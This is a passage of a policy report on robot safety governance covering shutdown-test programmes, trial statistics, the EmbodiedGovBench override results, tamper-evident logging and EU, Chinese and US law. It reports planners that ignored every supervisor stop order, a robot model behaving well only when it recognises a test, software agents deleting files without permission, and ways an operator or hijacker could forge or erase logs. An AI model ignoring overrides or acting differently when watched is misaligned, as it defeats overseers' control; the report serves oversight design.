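Manufacturers play a large part in writing these rules. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that Agility proposed the balancing-robot standard, and Tech Briefs lists the American delegation's leaders as one person each from Boston Dynamics, Agility and a trade association. Novanta, a supplier that takes part, describes meetings of manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Manufacturers know the machines best, but they also have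 to sell them. Outside testers could offset this conflict of interest by publishing results that the committee would find hard to ignore.

### A test programme for an independent body

An independent body could test a robot's shutdown in the following conditions without waiting for the standard.

| Condition | What the tester does | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| In mid-task | Orders stops at random moments, such as with one foot in the air or a hand in a drawer | A stop that works only from a standing position |
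| Under load | Repeats the stops with the heaviest permitted load and with an open container of water | Falls, spills and dropped loads |
| Near people | Places crash-test dummies around the robot, and has it support one | A robot that kneels or falls on somebody |
| With the network down | Cuts the connection before and during the stop | A stop that depends on a distant server |
| After an update | Repeats the tests on the new version, and orders a stop during installation | Settings that the update changed |
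| With a damaged sensor | Covers a camera, or disconnects a sensor in the foot | A stop that needs perfect information |
| With a model that may recognise a test | Orders stops without warning during ordinary work | Good behaviour that appears only in tests |

A model may recognise a test from an empty hall, a row of dummies or the wording of its instructions. The tester can make this harder by giving the stop commands at a customer's site, with the agreement of everyone there, and can then compare the results with those from the laboratory.

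The tester can also avoid the problem by replacing the robot's model with a program written to keep the robot moving after a stop order. If the safety controller still brings the robot to a safe state, what the real model would have done matters much less. The maker has to provide a way to install this program, and the test should take place behind barriers.

For each stop, the tester should measure:

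- **Time to stop.** The robot may stop walking after one second and need another four to kneel, so the tester should record both times.
- **Distance travelled.** This runs from the robot's position at the time of the order to the furthest point that any part of it reaches. Automate's *POSITRON Whitepaper*, by a vendor, proposes adding a "fall zone" to the usual safety distance. For a robot 1.8 metres tall, that is at least 1.8 metres in every direction, and more if it falls with its arms stretched out.
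- **Force on contact.** Sensors in the dummies record the peak force and where it lands. Velagapudi warns that a blow to the throat could cause serious injury at a fraction of the force a robot needs to carry a heavy container.
- **State reached.** The tester compares the robot's final posture and load with the safe states the maker declared beforehand.
- **Restart.** The tester releases the button, restores the network and has the model order a movement. The robot should stay still until a person resets and restarts it.

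The maker should declare the maximum time, distance and force for a stop before the trials begin, and any stop that exceeds one of them should count as a failure. The tester should also count unprompted stops during normal work. A robot that stops without being told to every ten minutes would pass most of these tests, but its owner would soon look for a way to disable the stop.

### How many trials are enough

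Suppose a robot's stop fails 1% of the time. The chance that it would succeed in 300 independent trials in a row is:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of trials. The table assumes that each trial takes five minutes, including the time to stand the robot back up.

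| Trials without a failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | Below about 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | Below about 1 in 1,000 | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | Below about 1 in 10,000 | 2,500 hours |

Ten robots tested side by side could finish the last row in about six working weeks, though many would need repairs along the way.

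The difference between the rows matters most when stopping a whole fleet. If 10,000 robots receive the order, about 100 keep moving if each has a 1% chance of failing to stop, compared with about one if the chance is 1 in 10,000.

If the stop fails once during testing, the tester needs about 473 trials, instead of 300, to support a failure rate below 1%. If the maker then redesigns the stop, the count has to start again because the earlier trials tested a different design.

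Dividing the 300 trials equally among the seven conditions would leave about 43 for each, enough to support only the claim that a condition's failure rate is below about 7%. Showing that the rate is below 1% in every condition would take 2,100 trials, or 175 hours. That is a reasonable amount of testing for a product that will sell in the thousands.

All these figures assume that the trials resemble real use. Three hundred stops on a flat laboratory floor are evidence only about stopping on flat floors. They also do not show whether the robot would stop during an attack, because an attacker will look for a case the tester left out.

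Trials can't confirm the very low failure rates that makers quote for safety circuits either. MiR quotes a dangerous failure rate of 2.82 × 10⁻⁷ an hour for the overspeed stop on its wheeled robot, or about one failure every 3.5 million hours. Engineers derive such figures from the reliability of the parts and the design of the circuit. Trials are better at finding design mistakes, such as a deadline that is too short for a robot carrying a heavy box.

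### Simulation, sampling and updates

A simulator can run 30,000 stops overnight and include postures that would wreck a real robot. Its best use is to find the worst cases, which the tester then repeats on a real machine. Simulated successes should not count towards the 300, because a simulator leaves out whatever its designers did not think of, such as a sticky relay or a wet floor. To judge how far to trust the simulator, the tester can use it to predict the stopping distance and final posture before each real trial, then compare the predictions with the results.

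The tester should choose robots at random from a warehouse or buy them anonymously, since a maker might prepare a special one for the test. The tester should also use several robots. If 5% of production has a badly fitted connector, a single robot will probably not have the fault, and all 300 trials will miss it. A sample of ten has a 40% chance of including a faulty robot, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. The tester can stop most of the robots a few times each and use only a few for the long series.

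Retesting everything after every update would be too slow. An update to the motion controller or the safety controller should trigger a full retest, because it can change how the robot stops. An update to the AI model matters less if the stop is independent of it. But the new model may make the robot walk faster or lift things higher, so that it has to stop from postures nobody has tested. The tester could record the robot at work for a few days, pick out its fastest and least stable moments, and test the stop from those.

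### What EmbodiedGovBench measures

A group whose work on approval layers and update gates appeared earlier has also built a test of whether people can control a robot's software. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, define seven things to measure:

- use of abilities the robot has no permission to use
- behaviour when sensors or other conditions get worse
- recovery from failures
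- whether rules still hold in a new setting
- safety after upgrades
- response to human override
- completeness of records

Their experiment covered five of these in a household simulator, with 25 scenarios for each of five kinds of test. It compared four planners. One pursued only task success, and a second was the same planner with added checks on permissions, versions and changing conditions. The other two imitated well-known research designs, one that scores actions by feasibility and one that writes its own control code.

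In the override scenarios, a simulated supervisor ordered the robot to stop or change its task.

| Planner | Orders detected | Orders obeyed | Tasks completed | Overall score in all 125 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With added checks | 100% | 100% | 52% | 0.94 |
| Scores actions by feasibility | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.72 |
| Writes its own code | 56% | 40% | 92% | 0.64 |
| Task success only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.58 |

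Two planners ignored every order and finished every task. This result supports the paper's main point, that they would have scored best on a test that counted only completed tasks.

The planners that ignored every order had a recorded response time of zero, the best possible value, because they never responded. They also had perfect marks for "override integrity". Because such scores can easily mislead, testers of real robots should report stopping times only for robots that stopped, along with the number of robots that did not.

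Twenty-five successes in 25 trials support a failure rate below about 11%, by the same calculation as before, but only for scenarios like these. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked whether a high score predicts fewer incidents in real use. The tests used no physical robot, the two research designs were simplified imitations, and the group wrote both the rules and the planner that followed them best. All four planners also scored almost perfectly on recovery, which the group attributes to scenarios that were too easy.

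The benchmark usefully complements physical trials because it can show that a planner fails to detect an order, but it can't test whether a robot that obeys the order stays upright.

### Who could run the tests

| Tester | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| The maker | Everything | None |
| A supplier's laboratory | The supplier's own parts, and designs that customers share | Limited, because the supplier wants to sell parts |
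| A commercial certification laboratory | Whatever its contract provides | Moderate, because the maker usually chooses and pays it |
| University researchers | Robots they can buy or borrow, usually without the source code | High, unless a maker funds the work |
| A public testing body | Whatever the law obliges makers to provide | High, if it has its own budget and staff |

Figure, the American humanoid maker, has set up its own safety centre. According to Kowatek, the company promised to test how stable its robots are, how well they detect people and pets, and how safely their AI behaves, and to tell customers the results. It also arranged for an outside laboratory to certify the battery, the electrical system and the safety control system. The company's own tests would be more convincing if an outsider could choose the conditions and repeat the tests.

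Agility is building Nvidia's computer and safety software into Digit's system for detecting people, and has also joined Nvidia's inspection laboratory. Nvidia's engineers are well placed to find mistakes in how customers use their parts, but they have less reason to look for faults in the parts themselves.

The university researchers who found the flaws in Unitree's robots did not need the company's permission. But such researchers would struggle to run the test with a replacement model on a robot that accepts only signed software, unless the maker signed that model for them.

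A public body, or a certification laboratory it appoints, seems best placed to run the full programme. Makers could pay into a common fund so that no laboratory depended on pleasing any one of them. The contract would need to guarantee the tester robots chosen at random, access to the safety controller's records, a signed replacement model and the right to publish failures.

Vermeer and colleagues worry that there might be too many robots to inspect. This is less of a problem for stop tests, because the work grows with the number of designs and updates rather than the number of robots sold. A maker with one humanoid and four major updates a year would need five full test programmes in the first year. At 175 hours each, that is about 875 hours of trials, whether it sold 1,000 robots or 100,000.

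## Tamper-evident logs

After an accident, an investigator has only the damage, the witnesses and whatever the robot recorded. The robot's records are more useful if they are tamper-evident, meaning that an outsider can detect later changes or deletions, even if nothing prevents them.

The methods behind tamper-evident logs are routine in computer security, but for general-purpose robots they appear mainly in draft specifications. From January 2027, EU law will require some machines to keep records, but it will not expressly require those records to be tamper-evident.

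### What an investigator needs

Suppose a care-home robot pours boiling water over a resident's hand. Investigators can't tell from the injury alone whether the robot's camera missed the hand, a visitor told it to pour, an intruder was steering it, or the model was pursuing an aim of its own.

Two published formats cover some of what the investigator would need to tell them apart. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) drafts an open standard for a robot's equivalent of a flight recorder. RCAN, the draft protocol with the approval gates, includes a sample log entry.

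| Record | What it could establish | Ethical black box draft | RCAN's sample entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor summary | Whether the robot detected the hand | Optional readings, camera stills and sound clips | None |
| Instruction | What somebody asked for | Optional text of the command | Sender and type of command |
| Model and software versions | Whether approved software was running | Optional robot version number | Model and its provider |
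| Proposed and executed action | Whether the arm did what the model intended | Optional decision, with commanded and actual joint positions | Type of command and its outcome, such as "ok" |
| Approvals | Whether anyone agreed to the pour | No field | A flag for escalation |
| Overrides | Whether anyone tried to stop it | Optional user commands, such as "Halt" | A separate entry for each command |
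| Location | Whether the robot was allowed to be there | No field | The robot's identifier, but not its position |
| Who was in control | Whether a person or the model moved the arm | No field | Sender, and details of any AI model involved |

Neither format would be enough for the care-home case. RCAN records commands as it sends them, so its entry could confirm an order to move the arm but not where the arm went. The black box draft allows for much more information, but almost all of it is optional. Apart from housekeeping data such as the date and a checksum, a robot's regular records must contain only the time on its clock. A maker could add the missing items in a free field, and the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) recommends recording location and the operator's behaviour.

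Approvals are stronger evidence if the log keeps the signature from the owner's phone, because the robot can't produce that signature itself.

### From flight recorders to robots

Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield and colleagues, 2020), early models stored the time, navigation data, the pilots' control movements and the position of the wing and tail surfaces. Modern ones store more than 1,000 measurements. The paper puts their capacity at 17–25 hours, compared with as little as 30 seconds for a car's recorder. Both types of recorder overwrite their oldest data.

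The ethical black box works the same way. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot. But the draft lets a maker install the recorder as software on the robot's main computer, where a hijacker could reach it. A separate device with a one-way connection would be harder to alter.

The draft suggests storing joint positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera still every ten seconds, or less often for a slow robot. At a walking pace of 1.5 m/s, a robot covers 3 metres between readings and 15 metres between stills. It could pour a cup of water without a reading or a still capturing the moment. A better recorder would keep detailed data for the last minute or so and save it permanently after a collision, a stop or a person's override.

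A robot that goes back to work after an accident may also overwrite the evidence. An attacker could erase the evidence deliberately by sending thousands of trivial commands, so accident data needs its own protected storage.

### Three entries in a hash chain

The black box draft gives each record a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic checksum, which can reveal accidental damage but not edits by someone who also recalculates the checksum.

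A cryptographic hash function, H, turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the common SHA-256 function. Changing one letter of the data produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. A hash chain uses these fingerprints to tie each entry to the one before:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the text of an entry, hᵢ is its fingerprint, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value, h₀. The care-home log might contain these entries:

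| Entry | Text | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:02:10 Resident asks for tea | h₁ = H(h₀ ‖ m₁) |
| 2 | 15:04:31 Nurse refuses permission to pour | h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ m₂) |
| 3 | 15:04:40 Robot pours | h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ m₃) |

If the care home changes "refuses" to "gives" in the second entry, an inspector who recalculates that entry's fingerprint gets a value that doesn't match the stored h₂. If the care home replaces h₂ as well, the second entry passes but the third fails, because the robot calculated h₃ from the old h₂. Replacing h₃ then makes the fourth entry fail, and so on through every later entry.

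The chain also establishes the order of events, which timestamps may not. In the black box draft's example, a "Run" command timestamped 08:40:27 sits between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is probably a copying mistake, but in a real log an investigator would have to work out whether the command's position or its timestamp was right.

### Lodging the latest value with an outsider

A hash chain alone cannot reveal tampering by someone who controls the whole log. They can alter one entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it, and the forged chain would pass every check. A log with one entry a second has about 31.5 million entries after a year, which a laptop could process in minutes.

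Regularly sending the log's latest fingerprint to somebody outside the operator's control, such as an insurer or a public body, limits how much the operator can rewrite undetected. If the robot sends a fingerprint every ten minutes, the operator can rewrite at most the last ten minutes, because a change to anything older would produce a different fingerprint from the one the outsider holds.

Sending an outsider 144 fingerprints of the log a day takes only about 4.6 kilobytes, plus connection overhead. The outsider can't reconstruct the log from the fingerprints, so the household's conversations stay private.

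But after an accident, an operator would want to rewrite the last ten minutes of the log. The robot should also lodge a value immediately after a collision or an emergency stop. A hijacker could block that message, but the outsider would notice when the next one failed to arrive. A robot that connects only at its charger leaves a much longer gap, perhaps a whole day. The one-way outgoing cable described earlier would be enough to lodge values, since the robot needs no reply.

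### Signatures, counters and trees

The protected chip that handles attestation can also sign each fingerprint, so outsiders can check which robot produced a log but can't forge one. A hijacker who controls the main computer can't copy the chip's private key, but may be able to make the chip sign a rewritten log.

A protected counter in the signing chip makes rewritten entries detectable. The chip numbers each signature, and the number can only go up. Suppose the chip has signed 500 entries and a hijacker rewrites entry 400. Every entry from there on needs a new signature, but the chip will number the next one 501, so the forged log would jump from 399 to 501. An inspector can also compare the chip's current count with the last entry's number to see whether anyone has cut entries off the end.

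Sometimes an investigator needs only one entry, and the owner has good reason not to hand over the rest. A Merkle tree lets the investigator check that entry without seeing the others. The computer hashes each entry to produce a fingerprint, joins the fingerprints in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats until one fingerprint, the root, remains. The robot deposits the root with the outsider.

To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the owner supplies the entry and one neighbouring fingerprint from each level. The investigator combines them step by step and checks that the result matches the root. Each level has half as many fingerprints as the one below, and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, so proving one entry among a million takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. The owner could still withhold a more relevant entry, so an investigator should be able to demand all the entries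 from a given period.

### RCAN's shared key

RCAN chains its log entries with codes calculated by HMAC-SHA256, a hash that also depends on a secret key. Someone without the key can't calculate valid codes for an altered log. But checking a code means recalculating it with the same key, so anyone who can verify entries can also forge them. If the care home and the inspector both hold the key, a valid chain doesn't prove which of them wrote it.

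According to RCAN, a change "by any party, including the operator" breaks the later hashes and is therefore detectable. This is true if someone edits an entry without recalculating the later hashes, but an operator with the key could recalculate the whole chain. The protocol's safety description doesn't mention storing hash values with an outside party.

RCAN separately signs every message with the robot's private key. If a protected chip holds that key, the operator can't easily forge a command. However, the sample log entry doesn't include its message's signature. Even if it did, the operator could delete a command and recalculate the chain without invalidating the remaining signatures. Signing the chain's latest fingerprint together with a counter, and storing the result outside the operator's control, would close this gap.

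### True, complete and intelligible

Tamper evidence protects a log only after the robot has written it. The entries can still be wrong from the start.

An Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and search teams recovered its recorders almost two years later. The data helped investigators establish that the airspeed readings had become inconsistent, probably because ice blocked the sensors, and that the aircraft then stalled. The flight data recorder had stored the false speeds as it received them, and investigators could tell they were false by comparing them with other measurements. It had not stored the speed shown on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was flying.

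Driverless cars raise a similar problem when their software misinterprets sensor data. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi in San Francisco that dragged a pedestrian because its software misclassified the situation and pulled the car over instead of keeping it where it was. A log of only the software's conclusions would have preserved the mistake without the sensor data needed to recognise it. Even a full record doesn't help a regulator who receives only the company's summary. The robotaxi's operator, Cruise, later admitted that its report to a federal regulator had left out the dragging.

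An experiment with a black box on a robot shows how missing data can affect an accident investigation. For *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged two incidents with volunteers in a mock warehouse. One man wore a powered exoskeleton, a frame that helped him lift. Its recorder saved 12 values a second, including muscle signals and the position of each elbow. Two volunteer investigators, who did not know the script, then interviewed the witnesses and read the log.

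In the more serious incident, a box fell on the wearer. His manager blamed his emotional state after an argument, but the log had dropped to zero on every channel at that moment, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. The other incident was a scuffle in which the wearer may have pushed a colleague. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that he hadn't. But a fault had kept the muscle signals out of the log, so the investigators had little confidence in that conclusion.

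The experiment supports fitting robots with recorders, but the team that ran it had also built the recorder, and a total power loss is about the easiest failure to find in a log. The muscle signals were missing because of an ordinary fault, but a hijacker could cause a similar gap on purpose.

A robot can make omissions easier to notice by numbering its log entries and writing one every second, even when nothing happens. The safety controller should also keep its own record of motor currents and stop commands. If the main computer's log shows the arm was still while the controller's record shows the motors were drawing power, one of the records is wrong.

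An accurate and complete log may still fail to explain a decision. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that a black-box recorder could store the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning and so reveal exactly why the robot decided wrongly. That is plausible for a program with explicit rules, but not for a large neural network. An explanation that the model writes for the log may not give the real cause of its decision.

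Investigators can instead save the model's exact inputs and version, rerun the model, and change one thing at a time. If the model stops pouring when they make the hand easier to see in the image, poor perception is a likely cause. This requires the original images and a copy of the original model, and the maker may have replaced that model by then.

### Storage and recording in homes

The example in the black box draft uses an image of about 300 kilobytes. Saving one image that size every ten seconds takes 2.7 gigabytes a day, or about 1 terabyte a year, which fits on a cheap drive. Continuous video at 5 megabits a second takes 54 gigabytes a day for each camera, or nearly 20 terabytes a year. Most robots will have to keep detailed recordings briefly and summaries for longer.

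Privacy is a harder problem than storage. Gong and colleagues warn that robots run by large AI models can expose private spaces, people's identities and patterns of behaviour. A year of location entries alone could reveal when a household sleeps and when the house is empty. An abusive partner or an employer could use the log for surveillance.

Collecting less data helps protect privacy. An entry such as "person 0.4 metres from left hand" reveals much less than a picture, but it depends on the same software that may have missed the person. One compromise is to keep summaries of ordinary work and save encrypted images only from the moments around an accident or an override.

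Access could depend on the type of record. The owner might read the summaries freely, while opening the images would take two keys, one from the owner and one from an accident investigator. An injured visitor needs a way to request the evidence, since an owner who caused the injury has a reason to withhold it. The robot should also log every access.

Deleting old recordings doesn't have to break the chain. The robot can encrypt each recording with a separate key and put only the fingerprint of the encrypted file in the log. Destroying the key makes the recording unreadable, but the fingerprint stays in the log as proof that the recording existed.

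### What EU law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets the main duties for robots. Makers have until 20 January 2027 to comply, according to van der Zwaan (2026). The AI Act sets separate duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk.

| Rule | What it requires | How long | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.1.9 | Evidence of legitimate or illegitimate interventions in software, changes to it, and interventions in certain safety-critical hardware | No period stated | 20 January 2027 |
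| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1(f) | A log of interventions and of the safety software versions uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload | 20 January 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation, Annex III, 1.2.1, second point (b) | Data on safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, in autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" | One year after collection | 20 January 2027 |
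| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of events over a high-risk system's lifetime, which providers and users must keep where they control them | At least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system; not directly for machinery |

The last row changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

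The Omnibus also took machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation so that they apply from 2 August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. A commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, lists the provisions to carry over. They include the duty to design systems that keep logs and the provider's duty to retain them, but not Article 26, which requires organisations that use a system to keep its logs too. Unless the Commission adds that duty, a care home that uses a robot might have no equivalent duty to keep the robot's logs.

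Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act expressly requires a tamper-evident log. The Machinery Regulation comes closer, because it requires a machine to collect evidence of changes to its software and to protect data critical to its compliance against "accidental or intentional corruption". A regulator could argue that this protection covers the logs, but the regulation contains no mention of hash chains, signatures or lodging. The AI Act requires logging but doesn't specify how an outsider should detect a forged log.

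The one-year duty covers only decisions by safety systems, so it might include a decision not to brake but exclude the planner's choice to pour the water. A maker could also argue that the duty does not apply to a robot with frozen weights, because such a robot has no self-evolving behaviour.

Trade unions object to the change. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI brake fails to detect a colleague and leaves no record that would show the driver or a safety representative the cause. The criticism partly overlooks the one-year recording duty, which may cover such a brake. But that duty wouldn't help the driver much, because the data are only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. The Regulation gives neither the driver nor an injured colleague a right to see them.

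Manufacturers warn in a *Joint industry position* that the technical standards for software protection and the five-year log were not due until late 2026, leaving too little time to redesign machines. The standards could settle what counts as adequate protection for a log, so products released before then may differ widely.

Home robots may be exempt from these duties. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A Wi-Fi-connected humanoid that washes dishes might qualify, although the legislators probably had simpler machines in mind.

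## Existing law, enforcement and cost

The EU's record-keeping duties are part of a wider law on machine safety, the closest thing to general rules for robots in any jurisdiction discussed here. China has begun planning such rules. American lawmakers have focused on robots' country of origin.

### The European Union

The Machinery Regulation will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Makers of most machines can assess their own compliance, but an outside body must assess machine-learning safety systems with "self-evolving" behaviour. That term may not cover robots with frozen weights.

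The duties that will replace the AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply until August 2028. For about 18 months before that, a new AI-controlled robot will have to meet the machinery rules but not the extra duties, such as those on human oversight.

### China's planned standard and export licences

On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. It has so far asked only whether to begin writing the standard, with comments open until 9 December, although Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026) refers to draft standards. According to N1's *Kina uvodi etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026), a Bosnian report, the project is one of nine, each with 18 months for drafting, so the standard may not be finished before mid-2028. The main drafters include the robot makers Unitree, UBTECH and AgiBot.

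Under the proposal, a humanoid would have to identify itself as a robot whenever it was switched on, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), a state-media report. Users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance and could turn off the robot's emotional mode with one touch. These rules would protect people from manipulation but do little to contain a robot. The one-touch control, for example, leaves the robot running. Physical limits may come from the other planned standards, which include electrical and mechanical safety, according to unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026).

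Each robot would also carry a unique, tamper-proof identifier. If the identifier were stored in a protected chip, an inspector could use it to trace the robot to its maker, its accident records and any recall. The identifier would not restrict what the robot could do, and a skilled person might still replace the chip.

China's export licences are further along. From 29 December 2026, exporters will need one for any legged robot that meets a single criterion on a list. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026) gives the criteria, which include:

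- a weight of at least 80 kilograms with batteries
- a top speed of at least 20 km/h
- a range of at least 15 kilometres
- the ability to climb an obstacle 30 centimetres high

Robots with wheels on their legs have higher movement thresholds, such as 25 km/h. Radio or satellite communication is also on the list. Read literally, that would cover nearly every robot with Wi-Fi, but *China to impose export controls on some robots* (UA.News) refers to "specified" capabilities, so the official criterion is probably narrower.

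China's export licensing rules appear to largely exempt finished two-legged humanoids, according to DT Next's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots*. They do cover certain software and technology for all legged robots, including dexterous hands and systems for training models. An analyst quoted by DT Next says China wants to keep such technology from foreign militaries. The rules govern which products may leave China and set no limits on what a robot may do once it is in use.

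### Federal action in the United States

No American agency has full authority over home robots. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, reports that the Consumer Product Safety Commission has not finalised any mandatory standard for consumer robots that run on AI. The commission's framework assumes a product stays much the same after it leaves the factory.

The strongest federal measure so far concerns imports. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio equipment, moved to ban imports of new foreign-made humanoid robots on national security grounds, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026).

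Several bills would restrict the use of Chinese robots. The American Security Robotics Act, from Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies tied to foreign adversaries. The ban on operating them would begin a year after enactment and would not cover consumers or private companies (Fox News, *US targets Chinese robots over security fears*). The military and police could still study such robots if the machines could not exchange data with China (Newsmax, *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots*, 2026).

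The GUARD Act is meant to keep Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots out of critical infrastructure. A House subcommittee held a hearing on it in July, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). The same month, the House passed a separate bill to bar the military from using Chinese robots, according to Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (2026).

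These measures address a real concern, since Unitree sold a robot dog with an apparent backdoor. But they apply based on a robot's origin, so an American robot with the same flaw, or with no working stop, would remain legal.

One bill addresses shutdown, though it covers AI models generally rather than robots specifically. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a "kill switch" in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and let the developer decide whether to use it. In September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that the open-ended requirement might also cover search engines and software that doctors use for prescriptions. He proposed that a committee study the risks first, but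 Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

### The Massachusetts bill

Massachusetts came closer to passing a law about what people do with robots. Bill H.5444, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts House of Representatives, 2026), would make it a crime to manufacture, sell, own or operate a robot equipped with a weapon, with a minimum of 18 months in custody for a first offence. It would also ban using a robot to threaten, criminally harass or physically restrain someone.

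The bill exempts the military, some defence contractors and police work such as bomb disposal. Police would need a warrant to send an armed robot onto private property whenever an officer would need one to enter. Anyone harmed by a violation could sue, and would recover their legal fees if they won.

The wording leaves some cases unclear. A weapon must be a device "designed to threaten or cause" injury or death, so a robot holding a kitchen knife probably does not count as armed. The ban on restraint has no exception for care, and might cover a nurse who uses a robot to hold a confused patient in bed. The offences also require a person to act knowingly, so a hijacker would be guilty, but nobody would be if the robot's own model caused it to block a doorway.

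The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026, with support from Boston Dynamics and a trade association, according to Mondaq (2026). California's legislature had passed a similar bill unanimously in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it restricted the police too much.

The Massachusetts Senate did not vote on H.5444 before formal sessions ended on 31 July. On 2 September, LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) still listed the bill with the Senate's budget committee, where it had been since 21 May. NEPM's *Wheelchair repair bill stalls as legislature ends formal session* (2026) reports that supporters of another stalled bill hope to pass it in an informal session, and H.5444 could in principle pass the same way. The legislature's term ends on 5 January 2027, according to Boston 25 News' *Mass. senator says Beacon Hill 'paralysis' is delaying energy affordability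 bill* (2026), and unfinished bills expire then.

### What no law yet addresses

The table compares these measures with the restrictions discussed so far. It leaves out laws written for drones and cars. The EU entries apply from January 2027 unless they give another date.

| Restriction | EU (adopted) | China (planned) | US federal | Massachusetts (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where a robot may go | A defined movement space | None reported | Proposed: no Chinese robots in critical infrastructure | Warrants for armed police robots on private property |
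| Human approval | Oversight duties due by August 2028, but no gate | Only for intimate contact | None | None |
| Payments | None | None reported | None | None |
| Connections and updates | Protection of safety software, but no limit on networks | Encrypted storage of biometric data | Import ban on new foreign humanoids, whatever their connections | None |
| Self-modification | A record of software changes, but no ban | None reported | None | None |
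| Control of manufacturing | None | None reported | None | None |
| Hardware limits | Physical safety requirements | Mechanical and electrical standards | None | No mounted weapons |
| Shutdown | Emergency stop | Only for the emotional mode | Proposed: an off switch for advanced AI models | None |
| Tamper-evident logs | Logs, without an express duty to make tampering detectable | None reported, apart from an identifier | None | Public reports on armed police robots |

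None of the four would limit a robot's spending or its control of factories, require authorisation before actions such as mixing chemicals, or forbid a robot to change its own software. Robots can't yet run a supply chain, so the lack of a limit on factories is easy to defend in 2026. It is harder to defend the lack of an authorisation requirement, because software agents have already deleted files without permission.

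### Who the rules would cover

A ban on one kind of conduct can cover almost any machine. H.5444 has no weight or capability threshold, so it would treat a small drone and a humanoid alike. But a hobbyist can comply at no cost by not arming the drone. Expensive duties such as outside testing need a threshold, and makers will design products that fall just below it.

Ingold proposes four tiers of capability. The lowest covers fixed devices such as smart speakers, followed by mobile robots without arms, mobile robots with arms, and humanoids that care for people. A maker could avoid the third tier by selling a wheeled base and a pair of arms as separate products. China's export rules address a similar loophole by also covering legged robots that can be assembled into a controlled system.

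Weight is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger on its own. An 80-kilogram robot walking at 1.5 m/s carries 90 joules of kinetic energy, while a 40-kilogram robot running at 3 m/s carries 180 joules. A weight threshold of 80 kilograms would cover only the first robot, which is the less dangerous of the two. A maker could get under a force threshold by setting a low limit in software and raising it after the sale, so testers should measure the force the motors can produce with the software limit removed.

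The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A robot maker could stay below such a threshold by training a small model to imitate a large one, or by calling another company's planner over the internet. A rule could instead count every model that directs the robot, wherever that model runs.

Containment rules that apply only in certain places, such as hospitals or refineries, put the burden where mistakes do the most harm. But a maker can label a robot "for warehouse use only" and sell it to anyone, and a buyer can take it home. Such rules work better when they bind whoever operates the site rather than the robot's maker.

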